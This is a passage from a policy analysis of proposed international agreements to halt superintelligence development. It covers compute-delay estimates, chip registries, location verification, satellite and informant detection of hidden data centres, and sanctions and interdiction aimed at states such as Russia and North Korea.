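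DeepSeek V3 is a better test, because its developer worked under American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many as GPT-4's. V3 still scored higher than the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks. With g = 3, the formula predicts that a developer with that much compute would catch up after 20 months, and DeepSeek took 21.

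That close match is partly luck. V3 outperformed GPT-4, which suggests a higher g, but DeepSeek trained it partly on answers from its own R1 model, so some of the gain came from distillation. DeepSeek also had excellent engineers and could read everything that other laboratories published. The two cases suggest that g was close to 3 for a skilled developer with a few thousand good chips, and nearer 1.5 for someone with a handful.

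Neither case is much evidence about C. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, or whether present methods would produce it at any scale. If it took 100 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, a state with 26,000 H100e that was willing to train for four months would have about 1/385 of the compute it needed, and at g = 3 would wait about five and a half years. If it took only as much as GPT-6 Astra, the same state would wait a little over a year.

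The formula also assumes steady progress, which a single discovery could disrupt. If someone published a method that made training 100 times as efficient, a delay of 6.3 years would immediately shrink to 2.1, and a thousandfold gain would end it. Major methods have been published openly before, as Google did with the transformer in 2017. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that superintelligence will probably come from a new kind of algorithm that needs surprisingly little compute. The human brain is some evidence for this, since by one common estimate it does about as many operations a second as a single H100.

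Anthropic, by contrast, argues that algorithmic improvements multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, so the countries with the most chips will also find the best methods. This is a good reason to doubt that North Korea would make the discovery itself. It is less reassuring if a laboratory elsewhere publishes the discovery, because using a method can take far fewer experiments than finding it.

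### Should Plan A slow algorithms or compute?

*AI 2040* tries to keep g low. Under its Plan A, most improvement in AI would come from more compute, which outsiders find hard to get, and the two governments would discourage advances in algorithms, which spread easily. Where algorithms did improve, regulators would favour gains that depend on huge scale or are difficult to copy, such as large collections of training tasks. But the plan also makes AI research public so that each side can monitor the other. Russia and North Korea would therefore learn of any efficient new method that the rules failed to prevent as soon as everyone else did.

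Some critics would limit compute instead, partly because a vast stock of chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. Others would keep the ceiling on compute but restrict what researchers may publish. The scenario's defense against this second proposal is that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and for the two powers to trust each other.

Whether slowing algorithms or restricting compute holds outsiders back more depends on which leaks faster. Suppose Plan A halves g, the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3 to 1.5, but the world's stock of chips doubles every year and the same share of it keeps leaking to the non-member state. The state's compute then also doubles every year, so h is 2 and g × h is 3. The delay is 6.3 years, the same as if the coalition had frozen the state's compute and left algorithms alone. If the coalition could slow algorithms and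 also hold h to 1.3, the delay would be more than ten years. Plan A therefore needs the smuggled share of the world's chips to fall as the total rises.

Limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since researchers need chips for their experiments. MIRI's draft would restrict both compute and algorithm research. By these figures, that would hold outsiders back longest, as long as members obeyed the research ban.

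## How would a coalition find missing chips and hidden data centres?

A coalition could track chips from the factory and notice which ones go missing, or it could search for the data centres that use them. Most proposals rely mainly on tracking, because few plants make the chips, while a hidden data centre can occupy almost any building with enough power. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, none of which has to be large. But inspectors can't follow chips into a country that won't admit them, and Russia and North Korea would probably refuse.

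### Sales and factory records

Manufacturers' records are the best evidence of how many chips exist. An H100 combines a processor from TSMC with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory from another company. An auditor can compare both companies' output with the number of chips Nvidia reports, so hiding a batch would require falsifying records at several firms. To count China's own chips, the coalition would need the same access to Huawei's and SMIC's records.

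Once a server passes to a reseller, outsiders have little evidence beyond customs data. Trade records can expose a particular broker, but they are a poor measure of total smuggling. C4ADS (2026) used them to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for some 450 H100s. That is less than a thousandth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China.

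Exporters can also search corporate filings for a buyer's links to forbidden customers. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that this works as a check before export but cannot show what happens to the chips later.

### A chip registry

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and every later sale. As a first step, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that companies notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands.

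Plan A goes much further. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander explains that chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and that owners would need permission to resell chips. He rejects critics' claim that this would create a surveillance state, arguing that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way and that few people outside the industry would notice. He is probably right about the burden on the public, but prescription drugs still reach illegal buyers, and a coalition that feared superintelligence could tolerate far less diversion.

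Part of a system for tracking chips already exists. Since January 2026 the American government has required H200 chips bound for China to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where officials could record each one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the rules' success will depend less on how strict they are than on whether anyone can credibly audit the chips once they are in China, where owners can redirect them and shell companies can hide who benefits.

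A new registry would be incomplete from the start, because companies had sold millions of chips before it opened. Owners could also report working chips as broken. If 1 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100e failed each year, 200,000 would be removed from the registry, almost eight times the 26,000 that North Korea might be able to afford. The coalition could close this loophole by making owners hand in their broken chips.

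### Inspection

Inspectors can compare the registry with the machines in a data centre. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers that carried real labels, so inspectors would have to switch machines on and test them. They could test a random sample rather than every machine. If 1 per cent of the machines are fake, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are fake, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

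Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could check how chips are being used without exposing a company's secrets. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and a trusted computer would compare it with the work the company declared. Power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Security features inside the chips could also keep a log. These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they cover only data centres the coalition knows about.

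Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, report its claim that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The remaining 1 per cent of the present stock would still be several hundred thousand H100e. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, which would be cheap for an industry of this size.

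### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification can show, without an on-site inspection, that a chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance.

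No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance. If the reply arrives after time t, the signal has gone there and back at no more than the speed of light, c, and the chip can be no farther away than

d = ct/2.

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so over fibre the limit is about 1,000 km. The coalition should use the larger figure unless it can rule out a faster connection, such as a radio or satellite link.

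Any extra delay, whether from a slow network or interference by the owner, makes the chip look farther away than it is, and nothing makes it look nearer. A chip in China therefore cannot pass this test if its owner claims it is in Singapore, because even the southern tip of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip may be where it should be but on a bad connection.

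The test is harder near borders. The Chinese city of Shenyang is about 200 km from North Korea, so a server there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in North Korea. If the chip were 100 km from Shenyang, the round trip through fibre would take at least 1 millisecond, leaving the chip almost no time to sign the number. A coalition would need either many servers near such borders or inspectors.

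A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also put a cheap computer near the server to answer for the chip while it worked in another country. This is probably the most serious weakness, because the method relies on the key staying secret even when a government owns the chip and can take it apart. A smuggler could more simply avoid the test by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The coalition would notice that the chip had stopped responding and could question its last registered owner, but would not know where the chip had gone. Location verification can do no more than this for chips already in Russia or North Korea. It also would not stop a customer abroad from renting a correctly located chip.

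### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have demonstrated the delay test on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip is in, partly by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. The software is optional for customers, so a smuggler would not install it.

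The Chip Security Act, a bill by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, would require location verification for advanced AI chips and oblige chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial in favour of the bill. The verification could be fairly undemanding. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept timing checks through a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment text that would have the government consult outside experts and report to Congress within 210 days.

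Opponents say the bill would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the location feature to compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). That answers the objection about kill switches, but any software that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another target. A small program that only signs numbers would add much less risk than one that could change how the chip works.

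In July 2026 the Chip Security Act was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The Washington Sun reported that on 3 December Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the defence bill. Even if the act passes, it will cover only American chips, and the millions already sold will be harder to bring under it than new ones.

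### Power, heat and satellite images

If the coalition cannot trace the chips, it can look for the data centre. A cluster of 26,000 H100s would draw about 40 MW day and night, and its cooling equipment would have to release almost all of that as heat. Satellites can photograph the fans and cooling towers, and some can also measure how warm a roof is.

However, the coalition could not tell from heat alone what machines a site was running. Bitcoin mines also use tens of megawatts around the clock, and Russia has many. A project could move into an old factory that already has a large power supply, or build beside a dam and never connect to the public grid. It could also release its heat into water. A river carrying 100 cubic metres a second would warm by only about 0.1°C if it absorbed all 40 MW.

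The chance of noticing a hidden data centre's electricity use depends on the country. Forty megawatts is 0.03 per cent of Russia's average electricity generation, so nobody could spot it in national figures. It is 1.4 per cent of North Korea's average generation, and a new, steady supply to one site there might cause blackouts elsewhere.

Satellite images are most useful during construction, when substations, generators and cooling plant stand in the open. Public documents can help too. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg found plans to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, with about 70 per cent of the chips meant for one complex near the Gobi Desert. The documents did not include how the owners would get the chips, and a plan is weak evidence that the chips ever arrived. A government trying to hide a project would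 not publish such documents.

Satellite images may reveal little about what is inside a building. Foreign analysts had watched North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon by satellite for years when, in November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a new uranium enrichment plant in a building there, which they said held 2,000 centrifuges. A data centre would be about as easy to hide. 26,000 H100e of Blackwell chips would fill only 145 racks, which would fit in a few hundred square metres, with the cooling and power equipment outside or underground.

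Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. But images and public information are among the few methods that need no permission from the state concerned, and an intelligence agency can use them to decide where to look next.

### Informants and spies

Many people have to know about a large covert project, including brokers, electricians and engineers. If each of n people has an independent chance p of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 people, that chance is less than 1 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and 61 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent. People's decisions are not really independent, but the example shows how much secrecy depends on their loyalty and fear.

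Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest methods to start with, because they need no new technology, but say nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower in a member state could speak to the coalition's inspectors and perhaps move abroad. A North Korean engineer would risk the lives of relatives, so p could be very low there. Information may also come late. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper photographs of its weapons work in 1986, about two decades after Israel had built its first bomb.

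Spies can work in a state that admits no inspectors and watch its suppliers abroad. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. These agencies could intercept brokers' messages, recruit a foreign engineer or break into a data centre's network. A coalition that included China would have an advantage, because most routes to North Korea pass through Chinese territory or Chinese companies. However, intelligence is hard to share, because a government that reveals its evidence may expose the person who supplied it.

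### The limit of 16 chips

The smaller the cluster the coalition wants to find, the better these methods have to work. MIRI's draft agreement would allow no more than 16 H100e in an unmonitored facility. MIRI chose this limit to prevent the training of superintelligence without covering most household computers, and it notes that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

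Some readers of MIRI's draft think a limit of 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs when the draft was published used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and had caused no catastrophe. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to perform that many operations. One reader suggested allowing 64 chips. Even if training became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years for such a run. A higher limit would also spare many universities and small companies from inspection.

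The objection is reasonable if efficiency improves only tenfold. At threefold a year, that would take just over two years. After four years of such gains, 64 chips could match the old frontier in about six years. MIRI wants a wider margin, so its training limit is only 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, 16 chips would take about four years to reach that limit, or two years with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues say new development methods could weaken the agreement, which suggests that even 16 chips might eventually be too many.

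New hardware also makes the limit stricter. A laboratory could break it by buying one standard server with eight Blackwell chips, which has about 20 H100e. Such a server draws less power than a few household ovens, and no satellite could identify it. The coalition might enforce the limit among its members through inspections and sales records, but it would have no way to enforce it inside Russia or North Korea.

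A developer could also use many small clusters, each within the limit, and connect them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* admits that the draft did not deal with this threat well enough. Training this way is slow because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralised run so far at about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. That small scale offers little reassurance, however, because a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training is almost 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow.

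### How much could China hide?

The AI Futures Project estimated how large a covert project could be under Plan A. Its figures can look contradictory because some are shares of China's chips and others are shares of the world's AI compute. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in audited sites. The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100e. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project of about 500,000 H100e, when the world has some 200 million.

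The table converts all of these to the same units, using the scenario's 200 million H100e for the start of 2029. The last column assumes that China owns 10 per cent of the world's chips, about its share in 2026.

| Plan A figure | Hidden H100e | Share of world compute | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.5% of China's chips unaccounted for | 300,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
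| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| Upper end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 14% |

The branch matches Alexander's figure if China has about a sixth of the world's chips, which is possible, while the median matches it only if China has half. Alexander may have taken the upper end of the interval, 1.4 per cent of the world's compute, and mistakenly applied it to China's chips. If so, American auditors could be confident of finding only about 86 per cent of China's chips, which is a much weaker guarantee.

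The world's stock would also keep growing until the deal took full effect in early 2030. If the stock doubled to 400 million, the median of 1.5 million would be just under 0.4 per cent of it, which is near the middle of the interval in proportional terms.

The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies equally well. It counts the chips China could collect without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though the United States might still have strong suspicions. It does not include the chance that the project is discovered after it starts running. The researchers call the estimate a best guess and say that their intuitions differed.

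Recent smuggling suggests that the interval may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China is about 3 per cent of the world's total, more than twice the interval's upper end. The smugglers took several years and faced far weaker controls than Plan A would impose, but they did not have the help of a government that had decided to cheat.

The covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. This fits the branch's 500,000 H100e if a leading laboratory had 15 million, and the median if it had 45 million. In the scenario, the project is still working in the 2040s, and one reader asked why it would need more than ten years when open laboratories had been about a year from superintelligence. The shortage of compute explains part of the delay. But by the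 formula in the last section, a thirtyfold shortage causes a delay of only about three years if training becomes three times as efficient each year, and more than eight years if it becomes 1.5 times as efficient. The long delay therefore depends on Plan A slowing algorithmic progress.

The AI Futures Project gives the covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding undetected and concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader objected that China could gain even if the covert project failed, because signing the deal would slow the United States. That is a reason for China to sign, but it makes cheating attractive only if China expects to get away with it or be punished mildly.

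### Trusting the first declaration

To find missing chips, a coalition has to know how many there were to begin with. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification is less "trustless" than its supporters suggest, because each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute, the monitoring devices, and the people who judge the evidence.

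North Korea caused this problem in 1992, when it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors analysed samples from the plant and found signs of several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

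Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object with a serial number. The coalition could check a country's declaration of its Nvidia chips against records from Taiwan and the United States. It would have to rely mostly on Chinese records for Huawei's chips, at least until it had inspected the factories for some time.

Much of the technology needed for this is also not ready. Friedman says that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, yet the scenario moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that verification can eventually work, but they expect that cheats could get round the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. A coalition that formed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on sales records, ordinary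 inspections and intelligence.

### What this means for Russia and North Korea

The Plan A model gives little direct guidance on Russia or North Korea. Russia would have to smuggle in nearly every chip and North Korea has even fewer sources, so both could hide far less than China, which has its own chip industry and a large lawful stock to divert from. But the plan would put inspectors in China's data centres and not in those of a state that refused to join.

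A cluster of 26,000 H100e would be 0.013 per cent of a world stock of 200 million. To notice its loss from totals alone, the coalition would have to account for all but one chip in about 7,700. If 1.5 per cent of China's chips were unaccounted for, as in Alexander's figure, the missing chips could make up more than eleven such clusters, and the totals would not show whether they were in China, in Russia or scrapped.

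MIRI argues that a coalition could still detect and deter outside projects if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The argument is most convincing for projects large enough to need many suppliers. A hidden cluster of 26,000 chips would matter little under Plan A, but under MIRI's proposed halt it could reach the draft's training limit in about half a day.

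The coalition would have to find a cluster that small through the people and companies involved. Russia has more trade, emigrants and foreign contacts than North Korea, so more people could reveal a project, but its bitcoin mines and large power grid would help hide the building. Informants are harder to recruit in North Korea, but the country would need foreign engineers and dozens of containers of servers, nearly all of which would have to come through China or Russia. If China were a member and searched that traffic, the Russian border would become the main gap.

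## What could persuade or press a state to join?

A state that joined would let inspectors in and help search for missing chips, which would solve much of the detection problem. A coalition could offer benefits to members and penalize states that stay out. Governments have used both methods for decades to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The methods have worked best when the target state depended on those governments for trade or protection. Russia and North Korea depend very little on the United States but a great deal on China.

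### MIRI's rules for non-members

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, said in November 2025 that states that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, under supervision. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their monitoring costs. The team expects small countries to hesitate over these costs, so it wants the United States and China to do much of the groundwork early on, when the most states would still be outside the coalition.

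Non-member states would get no AI chips or machines for making them. An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence. It applies a "presumption of denial" to such sales, meaning the regulator refuses them unless it has a special reason to agree. It also requires permission to sell a non-member any other chip with features of 28 nanometres or smaller, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. If the coalition often refused permission, it would hurt the non-member's whole economy. Russia's factories cannot yet mass-produce such chips.

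Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-member states, whose companies might otherwise undercut firms that pay for safety and monitoring. The ban would matter to a country with a strong AI industry, but Russia sells few AI services to the West and North Korea sells none openly.

Under the ban on assistance, members' citizens and companies could not fund, host, teach, publish or equip forbidden research in any country. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to do such research would risk arrest.

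A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to places the council approves or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. The rule should prevent a state from leaving with chips it collected as a member, but a government could refuse to hand them over. A cautious government might also decline to join a scheme that would be so hard to leave.

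If members had credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, they would normally start with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Russia has a veto there, so an appeal about Russia would fail. Members could then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks and seizure of chips to military strikes. A member that acted would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The coalition's own council would review each action. But the United States and China would at first be the council's only members, each with a veto, so it could not condemn an action by either of them.

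The earlier version also presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Russia could therefore face Protective Actions for training another model on the scale of Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, even if Sber only wanted a better assistant for its banking customers.

### Would Plan A's rewards be enough?

Plan A relies much more on rewards, including a share of the wealth that AI creates, though in Astral Codex Ten Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In its scenario, a yearly dividend for each citizen grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If Russia received a tenth as much per person in 2035, it would get $160,000 per person, roughly ten times its present annual output per person. If Russia believed the promise, forfeiting that money would be a larger loss than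 any sanctions could impose.

A state would have good reasons to doubt the benefits of joining. Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A state that gave up its AI programme in 2030 in return for money in the late 2030s might therefore never be paid. Alexander also writes that the models will be available to everyone in the world, so access to them would be no reason to join. To make access an incentive, the coalition would have to keep non-members from using its models, which is difficult when customers can hide behind front companies.

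Many governments want what these plans offer. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition could make a generous offer without giving up much compute. Supervised access to 20,000 H100e, a thousandth of the world's stock in May 2026, would give Russia about 16 times the compute of Yandex's three supercomputers in 2021.

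In return for access to frontier models, Russia would have to accept foreign inspectors, and it could lose that access in any later quarrel. Its government has been trying since 2022 to escape that kind of dependence. North Korea keeps most of its people off the internet and would probably care more about security guarantees and an end to sanctions than about access to models.

### A coalition of middle powers

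Another proposal would start without the United States or China. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers, such as Japan, Canada and the larger European countries, to form a coalition and use trade to get the superpowers to join. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would jointly impose the same penalties, so that the outsider could not easily single out one member for retaliation. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right to act in self-defence.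 As the coalition grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

The population threshold is harder to reach than the economic one. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's output but less than a tenth of its people. They would need India or several other large countries to reach the population threshold. They have some power over AI through Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips.

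Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an "outright impossible sell". He objects that it has no off-ramps and greatly rewards a member that breaks ranks, since Washington could offer one country a favourable trade deal and threaten another with tariffs. He also thinks using the chip supply chain as leverage would be economically suicidal. These are strong objections to a plan for coercing the United States, which could retaliate against every member.

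The plan is weak against Russia because most of the likely members already restrict trade with it and have little left to withhold. India is the important exception, since it buys large amounts of Russian oil and has been a source of Russia's AI servers. If India joined, the coalition could close that supply route.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite North Korea and Iran as "good historical examples" of how countries can respond when a state pursues dangerous technology, but they concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

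An offer delayed North Korea's pursuit of nuclear weapons for a time. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, which a US-led group of countries would build. Inspectors watched the frozen plant for eight years. In late 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the group never finished the reactors.

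The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set no penalty for leaving. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions on North Korea only after the country tested a bomb in October 2006. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts ten sanctions resolutions between then and the end of 2017. By South Korean estimates, the North's exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, but the country still has around 50 nuclear warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. MIRI's draft AI treaty would let members impose sanctions earlier, when they found evidence of a prohibited project and before it succeeded.

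North Korea has used theft to replace much of the lost income. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that it stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, and also used cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the US State Department put the total stolen that year at more than $2 billion. That total is almost four-fifths of the export income North Korea lost between 2016 and 2018. The Binance theft of October 2026 was worth more than twice that loss.

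Russia has also made these sanctions harder to monitor. A UN panel of experts investigated violations and reported on them twice a year until its mandate expired on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed an extension (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*). China abstained in the vote on the extension (Particle.news, *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*). By then Russia was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine.

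In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group. Russia cannot veto its reports, but Russia and China, which both had experts on the UN panel, do not take part. North Korea calls the team "illegal" (Reuters, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*, 2026). A coalition could avoid such a veto by keeping its monitoring body outside the UN from the start, but it would then lack the Security Council's authority to bind every state.

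Pressure has worked better on states that depended on the country applying it. South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for their defence. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened to reduce its support, and Taiwan closed a suspicious reactor in 1988 under American pressure.

Later cases have made it harder to persuade states to accept such bargains. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. North Korea's government said at the time that disarming had left Libya open to attack. It would probably make the same argument against any demand to give up a powerful AI programme.

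### What have sanctions done to Russia's chip supply?

Sanctions after the 2022 invasion disrupted Russia's chip imports for a few months, but the trade recovered. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, Russia imported about $2.5 billion of semiconductor technology in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021, partly because prices rose. The school also found that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods it needed for weapons, including electronics, were only about 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level.

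Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent on average for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, but by 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. Russian buyers therefore paid about 72 per cent more than they would have if their prices had risen at the same rate as other buyers'.

A premium of that size on AI chips would have a modest effect. The formula for how long denying chips delays a state gives a delay of about six months for a state with 58 per cent as many chips if training becomes three times as efficient each year, or 16 months if it becomes 1.5 times as efficient. The Finnish figure covers many kinds of goods, and a blanket ban on data-centre chips may raise their price more, but even if the price doubled, the six-month delay would grow by less than two months.

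Secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for trading with a sanctioned country, had a sharper effect at first. In December 2023 President Biden authorised the US Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Large Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, even for ordinary goods. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Turkey's fell by about a third in the first quarter.

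Traders then paid through small regional banks with little American business, or through intermediaries who charged a commission. China's exports to Russia rose about 4 per cent in 2024, to around $115 billion. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned two small banks near China's border with Russia, and Beijing retaliated against two Lithuanian banks. The coalition could put the same pressure on other banks, but a bank that exists mainly to serve Russian trade has little other business to lose.

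The United States has also tried to stop traders from replacing a blacklisted company with a new one. In June 2024 it put eight Hong Kong addresses on its export blacklist, so that any company registered there needed a licence. Brokers can rent another office, though this takes some time and money. Such sanctions work on companies that also want Western customers, such as the Foshan reseller that warned its clients about the new American rule in November 2026.

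### Can a coalition stop chips on the way?

Interdiction means stopping and seizing goods in transit. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to interdict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and related materials. More than 100 states have endorsed it, promising to share information and to search suspicious cargo under their existing legal powers. The initiative gives them no new powers. Russia endorsed it in 2004, but China never has.

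Those powers are weakest on the open ocean. Under the law of the sea, only the country whose flag a ship flies may normally board it there. The exceptions include piracy, slave trading and ships with no nationality, but not cargoes of weapons or chips. A coastal state has more authority within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of its shore, although foreign ships still have a right of innocent passage there, and it has full authority in its ports.

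The usual solution is to get consent. The United States has boarding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries that register many of the world's merchant ships. If Panama or Liberia takes more than two hours to answer an American request to board, the United States may treat the silence as permission. Governments can also persuade a ship's owner to send it to a friendly port.

| Year | Ship or aircraft | Cargo | What happened |
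|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *So San* | 15 Scud missiles under bags of cement | Spanish forces boarded it because it flew no flag; the United States let it go on to Yemen, which had bought the missiles lawfully |
| 2003 | *BBC China* | Centrifuge parts for Libya | The German owner agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed the parts |
| 2009 | Il-76 cargo plane | About 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons | Thai officials seized the weapons when it landed in Bangkok to refuel |
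| 2013 | *Chong Chon Gang* | Cuban fighter jets and missile equipment under sugar | Panama stopped it near the canal on suspicion of carrying drugs |
| 2016 | *Jie Shun* | About 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under iron ore | Egypt seized them after an American tip |

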